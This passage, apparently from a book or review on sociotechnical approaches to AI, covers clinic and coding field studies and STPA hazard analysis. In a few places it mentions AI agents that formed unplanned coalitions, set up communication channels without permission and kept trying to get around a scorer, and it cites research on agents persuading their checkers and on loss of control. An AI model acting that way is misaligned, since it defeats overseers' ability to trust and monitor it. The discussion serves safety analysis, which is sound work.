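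Liu also writes that AI agents do not form informal coalitions or experience responsibility as a moral burden. The claim about responsibility may be true, but the events of July seem to contradict the claim about coalitions, at least as a description of behaviour. The agents formed teams that nobody had designed, and some urged others to honour their commitments. Liu could reply that context still explains this behaviour without any need for loyalty, because the messages entered each agent's input and shaped what it did next.

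Scholars closer to the sociotechnical tradition put more emphasis on a system's surroundings. In *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI*, Donta, Saleh and colleagues (2026) accept that these systems plan and act with little human input, but argue that algorithms, data, organisations, regulations and social norms together produce the systems' behaviour. They find that earlier surveys mostly covered the technology and treated questions such as accountability separately. Their list of factors is sensible, but Mutch would ask which of them made the difference in a given case. In the July case, there is much better evidence for the role of the impossible tasks and the shared service than for that of social norms.

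Whether a theory should treat these systems as agents therefore depends partly on what it has to explain. A scholar can explain why OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July without referring to the agents' goals, because people made that decision. To explain why the agents kept looking for a way around the scorer after they had the answers, she needs to say what they were trying to achieve and what they had got wrong, but she doesn't need to decide whether they have experiences or deserve blame.

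The events of that week also test Liu's account. If context holds a group of agents together, clearing it should break the group up. OpenAI more or less did this when it erased the old message board on 6 July, but new agents had built another within two days. This suggests the model supplied something the erased messages had not. But Liu also counts tools and permissions as context, and the agents still had a shared service of the same kind, though OpenAI had tightened the limits on its use. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by running the same model with no shared service, and then a model with different training on the service as it was in July.

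## The same technology in different settings: the field evidence

AISI's July test compared several models in one set-up. Workplace researchers have more often studied one technology in several places to see how much the results differ.

### Two hospitals with the same scanner

The best-known comparison of this kind is about CT scanners rather than AI. Stephen Barley's *Technology as an Occasion for Structuring* (1986) describes how two hospital radiology departments began using the same type of scanner, which builds images of slices through the body from X-rays. Radiologists, the doctors who interpret these images, had traditionally given orders to the technologists, who position the patient and run the machine. The scanner unsettled this arrangement because running it well took knowledge that some technologists had and some radiologists lacked.

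At one hospital, which Barley called Suburban, experienced technologists ended up explaining the scanner to radiologists, usually tactfully enough not to embarrass them. The radiologists began to avoid the scanning room, and the technologists made more and more of the routine decisions. At the other hospital, Urban, the technologists were new to CT. Radiologists there gave them detailed orders, reversed some of those orders, and sometimes took over the controls. Urban's technologists gained some independence over time, but much less than Suburban's.

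This supports the weak claim and, as far as authority is concerned, the middle claim, since nobody could have worked out from the scanner who would be in charge of it. It is less clear which difference between the hospitals mattered, though the technologists' experience is the obvious candidate. Talking About Organizations, a podcast about management research, also stresses knowledge. In its account of the study, radiologists who did not understand the equipment eventually yielded to technologists who did. But any two hospitals differ in many ways, and comparing only two can't rule out the other differences.

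The scanner also had something like a common effect, because technologists gained influence in both departments. Barley was studying who made decisions, which is bound to depend on people, whereas a scan of the same patient would presumably have looked much the same in either hospital. Hunter (2010), in *Same technology, different outcome?*, identifies several later studies in which the same technology had very different consequences in very similar organisations. The size of the differences researchers find may depend on how directly the machine produces the outcomes they measure.

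*Artificial Intelligence in Practice*, an early ethnography of AI in radiology, is based on long observation of people at work in four radiology units of a large American hospital. Physicians there were often unsure of a diagnosis, and became more unsure after seeing an AI tool's conclusion. A vendor's accuracy figures would not have predicted this. But the hospital was trying out numerous tools in several kinds of diagnosis, so a difference between two units could have come from the tool, the unit or both.

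### One model in the clinics of Nairobi

Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave language models written medical cases and asked members of the public to work through the same cases with help from the same models. The models identified the right conditions far more often alone than people did when using them. This supports the middle claim for medical advice, though the models' input also differed, since they read the whole case when working alone but only what people thought to type when helping them.

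Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, tried a language model tool called AI Consult on real patients. Most Penda patients see a clinical officer, who has three years' training and a year's internship. AI Consult reads the patient's record as the officer fills it in and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal interrupts the officer, who must acknowledge it but may ignore the advice. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where Penda had given the tool to a random half of the officers. Independent physicians, who did not know which officers had the tool, rated a sample of 5,666 visits for errors.

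In the first month, officers had some training and then used the tool as they liked. Penda found that they often ignored good advice. From March 2025, Penda appointed enthusiasts in each clinic to coach their colleagues, and told officers how their handling of red alerts compared with their peers'. The model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, was the default throughout.

| Reduction in errors among officers with the tool | First month | After coaching began |
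|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Ordering tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

The tool's apparent value for diagnosis and treatment more than doubled with coaching, but Penda also changed the software during the first month. It rewrote the prompts so that the tool stopped asking for tests the clinics didn't have, and it sped up the alerts, many of which had been appearing too late to be useful. These changes altered the AI system without changing the model, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from coaching and how much from faster alerts. Some of the improvement could also be due to chance. By a rough calculation from the published margins of error, chance alone would produce a change at least this large about 7% of the time for treatment and 18% for diagnosis.

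The evidence that the officers' behaviour changed is firmer. Penda ran the model silently for officers without the tool, recording the alerts they would have seen. At the start, between 35% and 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert. That share later fell to 20% among officers who could see the alerts and stayed at 40% among those who couldn't. Officers with the tool also began to avoid triggering red alerts. The share of their visits that set one off at the outset fell from 45% to 35%. Like the nurses in the invented clinics, the officers changed what they wrote because of the tool, which in turn changed the tool's input.

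OpenAI paid for that study and helped to write it. A team mostly from outside Penda then ran a randomised trial of an almost identical tool, again with GPT-4o. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. Within 14 days, 2.2% of patients had a treatment failure with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the team estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%, but the margin of error ran from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. They concluded that any benefit was probably modest.

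The two studies measured different things, so they don't show that the benefit disappeared because the trial had no coaching or added incentives to use the tool. Like the trial, the earlier study by Korom and colleagues found no significant effect on patients. A week later, 3.8% of those whose officers had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. In the trial, officers with the tool still wrote better notes, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. Many of them had probably used the tool before, since the trial began four days after the earlier study ended. The studies suggest that the tool improved the decisions officers recorded, but leave open whether patients recovered any better.

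Agweyu and colleagues also asked experts to review 1,000 red alerts, and the experts judged about 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3%, and not at all in the rest. If officers follow good and bad advice equally often, about 179 of the 1,000 alerts were both sound and fully followed (1,000 × 0.918 × 0.195). A perfect model would raise that to 195. Getting officers to follow 40% of the current model's alerts fully would raise it to 367. Nobody knows whether patients would benefit from the extra 188, but Penda clearly had more to gain from improving how officers used the alerts than from making the alerts more accurate. This is about the best support in these studies for the middle claim.

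The same trial contains evidence that the setting matters less than one might expect. The estimated effect favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, and varied between clinics little more than chance would produce. But the clinics all belong to one company and share record-keeping software, guidelines and audits. The tool may work differently in a rural public clinic where staff write notes on paper and type them up in the evening. Even at Penda, some officers used to complete the record after the patient had left to collect medicine, when the alert could no longer change anything.

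### Writing code and releasing it

Programmers leave detailed records of their work, so researchers can follow far more of them for far longer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to check before it goes into the product.

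The company got there in ten months. Developers who were active in a given month averaged 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Not all of this increase was due to AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after that developer started using AI tools, adjusting for company-wide changes in each month. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two stricter methods gave smaller effects that chance could explain, though He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

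Adopting AI raised output by 44% in collections of code that the company had started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Developers working on old and new code had the same employer and the same choice of tools. Older code may be harder for a model to work with because the reasons behind it were known only to people who have left. But the newer collections also used more modern programming technology, which may explain the difference instead.

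Seniority made little difference. Junior, senior and staff engineers gained between 27% and 42%, and the differences between them were within the range of chance. By contrast, Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that a 2026 study by Daniotti and colleagues found that only experienced programmers became more productive, although beginners used AI for more of their code. The firm in the first study had generous budgets and plenty of colleagues to ask, which may have helped beginners more than usual. The studies may also have measured experience and output too differently to compare.

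The company also changed how it checked code. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while automated review grew from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not have to undo changes more often than before, which is reassuring, but that measure would miss slow damage such as code that nobody understands. He and colleagues count the change in reviewing as part of the effect of AI adoption. A bank that required two people to read every change would probably have seen a smaller rise with the same tools. The doubling therefore depended on the company's practices as well as the tools, including a decision, or at least a habit, of letting more code through without a human reading it.

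In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, and measured output at successive stages of the work. The tools included "autocomplete", which suggests code as the developer types, and "supervised agents", which write and edit whole files while the developer watches.

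| Increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption | Autocomplete | Supervised agent |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

The gap between code and finished software therefore appears with both kinds of tool. AI may write wordier code, which would inflate the top row, but that can't easily explain the fall from commits to releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute this fall to the human work each stage requires, such as checking changes and deciding what is ready. They estimate that the *elasticity of substitution* between AI output and this human effort is 0.25. The elasticity measures how easily more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. A value of 0.25 means it does so poorly, and zero would mean it can't do so at all.

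Their model shows what this implies. Suppose the amount of code reaching a stage is multiplied by *A* and the human effort at that stage by *H*. With an elasticity of 0.25, the output of the stage is multiplied by

[θ*A*⁻³ + (1 − θ)*H*⁻³]^(−1/3)

where θ is the weight of the code in producing that output. Take θ as 0.5, purely for illustration. If the code doubles and the human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. If the code increases tenfold, output rises by 26%, and no amount of further code would raise it more than that. If both double, output doubles. A firm that buys a better model and leaves its checking as it was will gain little, and so will a firm that hires more checkers but has nothing more for them to check. This is joint optimisation, Emery's principle, in a form that one can estimate.

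A better model could ease this limit if its code needed less checking, because each hour of human effort would then produce more. The estimate of 0.25 therefore describes the tools of 2022 to 2025 and may not hold for later ones. It is also based on public projects, and the figures for releases cover only the minority of developers who had released something in the weeks before adopting the tool.

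### When the model improves and the people stay

Demirer and colleagues also provide the clearest evidence on the other side. They followed a fixed group of developers, who had adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, within three weeks of its release in 2025, as Anthropic released new models. The group's gain in commits declined and levelled off while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's leading models, then rose sharply when Opus 4.5 came out in November. For comparison, they studied developers who had adopted GitHub's autocomplete tool in mid-2022. The tool's model did not change during the months studied, and that group's gain did not grow after the first weeks. They conclude that better models, more than practice, explain why the gains from agents increased over time.

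He and colleagues saw the same models arrive at their company but declined to draw that conclusion. In their data, output rose with each developer's prior use of AI, which looks like learning but could also mean that productive people use AI more. To check their estimates of each new model's effect, they tested a fake release in August 2025, when none of the three models they were studying came out. The fake release appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones, because AI use was climbing so steeply across the company that almost any date would have looked like a turning point.

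That test also casts some doubt on the GitHub result but doesn't refute it. Steady learning should produce a steady rise, but the early users of Claude Code showed a decline, a plateau and then a jump. It is less certain that the model alone caused the jump, because Anthropic also updated the software around the model during 2025, and companies may have been encouraging their staff to use agents at about the same time. The autocomplete group is also an imperfect comparison, since accepting a suggestion takes less learning than directing an agent.

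The better model probably did raise these developers' output by itself. That counts against the view that outcomes depend on the setting alone, but not against the middle claim, since replacing one part of a whole can change a property of the whole. The evidence also concerns commits, an early stage of the work. Demirer and colleagues found that most of the gain had disappeared by the release stage.

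### What a single site leaves out

Much of the research in the sociotechnical and sociomaterial traditions follows one technology in one organisation. For *The Making of AI's Identity for Organizational Transformation*, Mohanty and Grundstrom (2025) spent 28 months studying a machine learning system that predicts when wind turbines will need maintenance. They describe how the company's experts gradually settled what kind of thing it was and what it was good for. Klenk's master's thesis, *Enacting Large Language Models at Work* (2026), uses the practice lens to study seven employees of a small German electronics manufacturer. Over one summer, the employees moved from trial and error to reusable prompts, and they took tasks back from the AI whenever its output proved unreliable.

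Klenk's observation could support almost any view of AI. The employees may have taken tasks back because the models of mid-2025 made too many mistakes, in which case a better model would have ended the habit. Or they may have done so because the firm was small and each of them would have had to answer personally for an error. They might then have kept checking even a nearly perfect model. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher would need to observe the same employees using a different model, or other people using the same one.

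A second site doesn't help if it has a different tool. Suppose that unit 1 of a hospital uses tool A and resolves 70% of its alerts, while unit 2 uses tool B and resolves 50%. The 20-point difference could be due entirely to the tools or entirely to the units. Tool B might even be better, if unit 2 is so short of staff that it would have resolved only 30% with tool A. Barley avoided this problem because both of the hospitals he studied had bought the same type of scanner, which is a large part of why people still read him.

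Long observation is a very good way to find out what to vary. Penda had staff follow officers around at every clinic and discovered that its alerts were too slow. Tests before launch had missed the delay because it appeared only when many officers used the tool at once. A statistician with only the error rates would have seen a disappointing first month without knowing why.

### A crossed design

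Researchers can separate the two causes by trying each model in each setting, which statisticians call a *crossed* design. In the following invented results, three clinics each try three models, and the figures are errors avoided per 1,000 visits.

| | Clinic 1 | Clinic 2 | Clinic 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Model B | 16 | 26 | 36 | 26 |
| Model C | 22 | 32 | 24 | 26 |
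| Average | 16 | 26 | 30 | 24 |

The models' average error counts across clinics differ by at most 6, while the clinics' averages across models differ by as much as 14. In the standard statistical breakdown, the clinics explain 59% of the variation in the nine results and the models explain 14%. The remaining 27% is *interaction*, meaning that a model's effect depends on where people use it. For example, models B and C have the same average, but C is the best choice for clinics 1 and 2 and the worst for clinic 3.

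This could easily happen. Penda chose GPT-4o partly because models that reason for longer would have answered too late for a busy officer. If model C is capable but slow, it will do well only where staff have time to wait for it. A study of clinic 3 alone would find that a more capable model made care worse, while a laboratory test would rank C first and not reveal the problem.

The pattern in such a table could count for or against the positions in this dispute. If the rows differed a great deal and the columns hardly at all, outcomes would depend mainly on the model, and a regulator could reasonably concentrate on testing models. Large differences between columns would support the weak claim. A large interaction between model and setting would give the middle claim its strongest support, because nobody could then rank the models without specifying where they would be used. The percentages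 would mean little outside the study, since adding a fourth clinic that never switched the tool on would make the setting look far more important.

None of the studies described here tests the strong claim directly. A crossed trial wouldn't either, because its table, like the arithmetic for the two invented clinics, is based on the assumption that a model is the same thing everywhere. Someone who denies that models have fixed properties could take a large interaction as a sign that much depends on the relation between staff and software. She could read a small one in much the same way, by pointing to the work people had done to make the three clinics alike. Unless she can name a result she would not expect, the trial gives neither her nor her opponents a reason to change their minds.

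Penda would be a good place to run a modest version of this trial. It built AI Consult so that any model can be plugged in, and it already knows how to coach its officers. It could randomly assign them to four groups, using either the old model or a newer one, with or without coaching. With about 100 officers, each group would have about 25. That is probably too few, because measuring how much coaching changes the newer model's value takes roughly four times as much data as measuring its average value to the same precision. The trial would also need to count errors instead of deaths or hospital admissions. Agweyu and colleagues report an estimate that detecting modest differences in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

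*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a study at two Nigerian clinics in which health workers drafted a plan for each patient and could then revise it after feedback from a language model. Physicians at the clinic saw the same patients and judged the plans without knowing which ones the model had influenced. Comparing two plans for the same patient yields more information from each visit because it removes the differences between patients, a large source of noise. Penda could also run several models silently on the same records and see what each would have flagged. That would cost little and would show how the models differ on real clinical notes, but it would not show how an officer with a full waiting room would respond to the alerts.

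## Risk analysis: looking for hazards in the whole arrangement

The Penda studies counted errors after officers had started using the tool. Safety engineers try to identify hazards earlier, ideally before anybody has built the system. Many think checking the parts is not enough, because they regard safety as an *emergent property*, one that arises from how the parts interact.

Weight is a different sort of property, because an engineer can weigh every part of an aircraft and add up the results. Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain in the *STPA Handbook* that this kind of analysis works only when the parts behave the same way separately as they do together and there are no feedback loops among them. The invented clinics met neither condition, since alerts changed how nurses kept records and the records changed the alerts. Air traffic doesn't meet them either. If every airline chose its own landing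 times, too many flights might arrive at Heathrow at five o'clock, even if each aircraft was sound and each flight plan sensible.

This is the middle claim applied to safety, and it doesn't need the strong one.

### Accidents in which every part worked

NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as the legs touched the ground. Sensors on the legs detected touchdown, but they also gave false signals when the legs unfolded in the air. This was normal for such sensors, but nobody had written it into the software's requirements. The programmers had also decided to start the software early, to spread the load on the processor. The most likely explanation is that the software treated a false signal as a landing and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. Leveson and Thomas point out that it is hard to say which part failed.

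They also describe a day when car ferries in Washington state came to a standstill. A rental company had fitted its cars with a device that disabled them if they moved with the engine off, as they might if a thief towed them. The ferries' motion triggered the devices, and nobody could drive off until enough tow trucks arrived.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, apply this reasoning to AI. The AUC of the title is a common score for how well a model tells cases apart. They accept that such scores are necessary but deny that a good score shows a system is safe. One of their examples is a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, which judged how ill patients were by the cost of their past treatment. Less was spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same conditions, so the program underestimated Black patients' needs. Its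 developers missed this even though they were worried about bias, and testing whether the model predicted costs accurately would not have revealed it.

### Challenger and the 737 MAX

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The cold that morning had stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets, an effect the physicist Richard Feynman demonstrated at a televised hearing. Kroll and colleagues are more interested in why the launch went ahead when some people at NASA and its contractors already knew about the danger.

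They rely on the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the decision in a 1996 book. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights. Because those shuttles had come home, people came to treat some damage as normal, and slightly worse damage then seemed only a small step further. Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance*. A few engineers repeatedly warned against launching in the cold, but pressures at NASA and the contractor kept their warnings from stopping the launch.

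Safe returns were a poor guide because a long run of them is compatible with a serious risk. If a flaw destroys one flight in 25, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is still 0.96²⁴, or about 38%. Similarly, OpenAI's tests carried on after several warnings in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack.

Boeing's 737 MAX had new software that could push the aircraft's nose down. According to Kroll and colleagues, business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around this software. Boeing told regulators that a version had worked well in a military tanker, the KC-46, and that this was evidence enough. Selbst and colleagues would call this argument a portability trap. The MAX version differed in important ways that Boeing did not tell pilots about. It could act on a single sensor, and when that sensor wrongly showed the nose too high, the software pushed the nose down again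 and again while the pilots struggled to raise it. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and regulators grounded the fleet for well over a year.

The O-rings failed in one case and the sensor gave false readings in the other, so neither is a pure example of an accident in which every part worked. Better rubber or a better sensor might have prevented these particular accidents. The cases are stronger evidence that organisations can turn a known or manageable fault into a disaster.

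Kroll and colleagues also draw their six "unlearned lessons" mainly from disasters. Rushed schedules and ignored warnings also occur in many organisations that avoid disaster, so studying only the disasters can't show how much these habits raise the risk. That would require comparing similar organisations with and without them. Still, several of the lessons fit what happened at OpenAI in July quite well, especially the one about different teams holding knowledge that nobody puts together.

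### STPA, with a shop that gives refunds

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) to find such problems in advance. She treats an accident as a failure of control, meaning that no person or safeguard kept the system within safe limits. STPA has four steps, illustrated here with an invented example.

An online shop has an AI agent that handles refunds. It reads a customer's message, looks up the order and can pay back up to £100 by itself. For larger refunds, it has to ask a supervisor. Customers can also phone the shop's staff, who can compensate them with store credit.

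Analysts start with the *losses*, which are outcomes that somebody with a stake in the system can't accept. The shop might lose money (L-1), or a customer might never get money that the shop owes her (L-2). Then they name the *hazards*. Leveson and Thomas define a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst surroundings:

- H-1: The shop has compensated a customer for more than it owes on an order. [L-1]
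- H-2: The shop still holds a customer's money 14 days after it became due. [L-2]

H-1 leads to a loss in the worst case, where the customer keeps the extra money, but an honest customer may send it back. Leveson and Thomas advise against hazards that name a component, such as "the model misreads the order", because they draw attention to one cause and away from the rest. A hazard must also be something the shop never wants, so "the agent sends refunds" is not a hazard, just as "aircraft in flight" is not one for an airline. Reversing a hazard gives a *constraint*, so H-1 becomes a rule that the shop must not compensate anyone for more than it owes.

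The next step is to draw who controls what, and what each controller learns in return.

| Controller | What it can do | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Set the agent's refund limit | Monthly accounts |
| Supervisor | Pause the agent; approve larger refunds | Complaints and waiting times |
| Agent | Send a refund | The order record |
| Phone staff | Give store credit | The customer; the order record |

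Drawing this can expose a flaw by itself. Here it prompts someone to ask how the agent finds out about store credit. The credit appears in the order record only overnight, so the agent doesn't know about it for the rest of the day.

In the third step, analysts ask how each action could cause a hazard. Leveson and Thomas say there are only four ways: not taking the action, taking it, taking it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, and continuing it for too long or stopping too soon.

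| Kind | Unsafe action |
|---|---|
| Not taken | The agent sends no refund when the warehouse has accepted a return [H-2] |
| Taken | The agent sends a refund when phone staff have already given credit for the same item [H-1] |
| Wrong time or order | The agent sends a refund before the warehouse has opened the parcel, which turns out to be empty [H-1] |
| Wrong duration | The owner raises the agent's limit for the Christmas rush and leaves it raised until March [H-1] |

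The last row is about the owner because duration matters only for something that continues, and a refund happens in an instant. Every row has to state the circumstances because the shop normally wants to send refunds.

Finally, analysts ask why each unsafe action might occur. Every controller acts on a *process model*, its picture of whatever it controls, and that picture may be wrong. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, gives the example of a computer that disables a spacecraft's thrusters in the air because its process model wrongly indicates that the craft has landed. Similarly, the refund agent treats a customer as uncompensated because its record is a day behind. The shop set up the record that way when only phone staff handled refunds. The supervisor won't notice the error because she monitors complaints, and customers don't complain about being paid twice.

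Analysts must also consider safe actions that go wrong during execution. For example, the agent might send a correct refund, get no confirmation because the connection drops, and send the refund again.

Suppose 2,000 customers a month ask for refunds, and 3% of them both write and phone on the same day. If the shop compensates all 60 of them twice, at an average of £40, it loses 60 × £40 = £2,400 a month. No test of the model alone would find this, because a refund is the right answer when the record shows no credit, and a more accurate model would give that answer more reliably. Testing the whole AI system on last year's orders wouldn't help either, because the overnight update has since filled in all the credits.

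A tester who knew about the delay from the analysis could easily reproduce it by giving the agent an out-of-date record. The shop could then have the agent ask customers whether they have already phoned, which would work with the honest ones. Or it could send all compensation through one service that blocks a second payment for the same item. Kroll and colleagues note that the second kind of fix is preferable under Leveson's approach, since it removes the hazard instead of adding somebody to watch for it.

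### What analysts have found in AI systems

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) is the most detailed attempt at a hazard analysis of an advanced AI system. Mylius found that AI companies' published safety frameworks described workshops and discussions with experts but no systematic way of looking for hazards. He then analysed an imaginary AI company whose researchers use an agent they can't fully trust. The system he analysed included the staff who maintain the safeguards, the people who check the agent's work, and several other programs.

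Some of the causes Mylius found were technical, such as a safeguard that nobody had tested properly, and others were human. Security staff might detect a problem but delay shutting the agent down because research managers, who had more authority, wanted a project finished. The agent might also persuade a human checker that its work was fine. Mylius had started from an earlier safety argument for the same scenario, and thought dealing with these extra causes would strengthen it.

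That comparison is a little generous to STPA, because the earlier argument was not meant to be complete. Mylius also says that other systematic methods might have found the same things. But events have since made his list look sensible. It included agents setting up communication channels without permission and staff being slow to stop them, and both happened at OpenAI about a year later. The staff seem to have been slow because they misunderstood what they were seeing, whereas Mylius had imagined commercial pressure as the cause. With 18 hazards on the list, some were likely to come true, so these matches don't show how well the method predicts.

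Researchers have also applied STPA to loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) emphasises that each AI may operate exactly as trained and still lead to a hazard. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) analyses the hazard of safeguards falling behind the model they are meant to contain. Its constraint is that safeguards must match the model's actual capabilities at all times. If they don't, the system must detect the gap and either improve the safeguards or restrict what the model may do. Somebody therefore has to keep measuring the model's capabilities, so analysing the whole arrangement includes testing the model.

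The method can also cover harms other than physical injury. *E-LENS* (2025) applies it to the ethics of AI and counts unfairness and damage to reputation as losses. The definition of a loss easily allows this, since it includes anything stakeholders find unacceptable. In practice, though, it is harder to agree on when a hiring tool has entered an "unfair state" than on when two aircraft are too close.

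Most of these are demonstrations by people who already favour the method. A better test would have two teams examine the same real AI system, one using STPA and the other an ordinary workshop, and check after a year whose list had covered the incidents that occurred. Leveson and Thomas report comparisons like this from other industries. In some, the analysts did not know that the system had already had an accident, and only those using STPA found its cause. These results are encouraging, but they are reported by the people who developed and teach the method.

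### Three layers of evaluation

STPA gives a company a list of things to check, but finding out how often they go wrong requires tests. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind, sorts such tests into three layers according to how much of the system's surroundings they cover.

*Capability* tests examine what the AI system produces. For the shop, they would check whether the agent reads orders correctly and applies the refund policy. *Human interaction* tests examine what happens when people use the system, for example whether the supervisor notices bad refunds or ends up approving everything late in the day. *Systemic impact* tests examine effects on institutions and society. If most shops used similar agents, customers might share advice on getting refunds they weren't owed, and shops might respond by making returns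 harder for everyone.

Weidinger and colleagues found that most existing safety evaluations were in the capability layer. Kroll and colleagues made a similar complaint in 2026, though they did not count evaluations. The imbalance has practical causes. A company can run a capability test on thousands of examples overnight, but a trial like the one at Penda's clinics takes months, and researchers cannot study effects on society by randomly assigning AI to half of it.

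The shop's double refunds don't fit neatly into any one layer. They depend on an overnight update and on two departments that don't communicate, and a study of how customers interact with the agent could easily miss both. The layers are a useful reminder to look beyond the model, but an analyst still has to find out how the particular shop works.

### A number for the arrangement

Some engineers want to put the arrangement into the calculation of risk itself. The usual calculation lists each accident scenario *s* with its likelihood *f* and its consequences *c*. In December 2025 Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, in *The Missing Variable*, proposed adding a factor for *sociotechnical alignment*, or STA:

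R = STA × {⟨*s*, *f*, *c*⟩ for every scenario}

STA measures how well the AI system, its operators and the organisation work together. Its value is greater than 0 and at most 2. A value of 1 leaves the risk unchanged, a lower value reduces the risk, and a higher value increases it. STA combines scores for the technology (such as how clearly the system's limits are explained), the people (such as their training) and the organisation (such as its safety culture).

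Flehmig and colleagues tried this on a system for refuelling ships with liquid hydrogen. An AI system predicts whether leaking hydrogen will, within 200 seconds, become concentrated enough to burn. Its warning gives operators time to act before an automatic emergency shutdown. Flehmig and colleagues compared a basic design with one that had two extra components, one to monitor the AI and one to check its input data. By the usual calculation, the extra components reduce risk because the AI misses fewer leaks. But Flehmig and colleagues argue that operators now have more to understand, and may not know what to do when the AI and its monitor disagree.

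Flehmig and colleagues are right that adding a safeguard can make things worse, but STA is hard to measure. Suppose the basic design has a 1% chance each year of an accident costing £10 million, an expected cost of £100,000, and extra components would halve that chance. If we treat STA as an ordinary multiplier, and the basic design's STA is 0.8, its risk is £80,000. The company should build the more complicated design if its STA is 1.5, which makes the risk £75,000, but not if it is 1.7, which makes the risk £85,000. Nobody yet knows how to tell 1.5 from 1.7, and Flehmig and colleagues say they haven't validated the variable or decided how to weight its parts.

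Multiplying by STA can also count the same thing twice. If engineers estimate the likelihood of an accident by watching real operators, that estimate already includes the effects of operators' confusion. Flehmig and colleagues concede that the usual calculation can include such things, but think people tend to overlook them. The upper limit of 2 is also odd, because it means a bad arrangement can at most double the risk, yet staff in the invented clinic A missed eight times as many of the model's flags as those in clinic B.

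It would probably be better to include operators' behaviour in the scenarios, where it can be measured. An engineer could run a drill in which the AI and its monitor disagree, and record how often operators respond correctly. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026), on a similar aid for operators, recommends STPA for designing such systems. STPA would help the engineer choose which disagreements to include in the drill, though it wouldn't produce a risk figure.

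### Where to stop, and how likely it is

STPA asks analysts to decide what is inside the system. Leveson and Thomas advise including the parts that its designers have some control over. The designers of a nuclear plant, for example, can prevent leaks but can't control the wind. With AI, different people control different parts. The shop chooses how it keeps records but can't change the model's weights, while the developer can change the weights but doesn't know about the shop's overnight update. If each analyzes only what it controls, both analyses may be sound and still miss the double refunds.

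Assessing risk is harder for the developer of a general-purpose model, who can't list every business that will use it. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argued that assessing the risk of such models is intractable unless the conditions in which they will operate are defined first. Makers of self-driving cars do this by specifying, for instance, the roads and weather in which the cars will drive. A developer could define similar conditions for refund agents, but customers will also use the model in ways nobody specified.

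The method also gives no probabilities. Kroll and colleagues report Leveson's view that the probability of such accidents is unknowable, and some failed estimates support her. The maker of one aircraft battery calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. Assuming the fleet flew 10,000 hours in that time, the calculation implied about a one in two million chance of two such events, so it is much more likely that the calculation was wrong.

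The shop can still use probabilities, because it has records of thousands of refunds and can count how many it paid twice. Without such a count, its list doesn't distinguish a mistake that happens sixty times a month from one that may never happen. STPA lets the shop rank hazards by how bad the losses would be, which is sensible for rare catastrophes. For frequent, small losses, it could borrow a practice that Kroll and colleagues describe from large technology companies. Managers agree in advance how much failure they will accept, and postpone new features once failures reach that limit.

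A common objection is that the analysis takes too much work. For a system with 20 control actions, analysts must answer 80 questions at the third step alone. If half of them reveal an unsafe action and each has three possible causes, analysts have 120 scenarios to write down and keep up to date. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) proposes using language models to help with the repetitive parts. Mylius answers the objection by citing a trial at Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months found defects behind at least four major incidents. Google thought that doing the analysis first would probably have prevented those incidents. An AI company that releases a new model every few months would have to repeat some of this work each time, though much of the diagram would stay the same.

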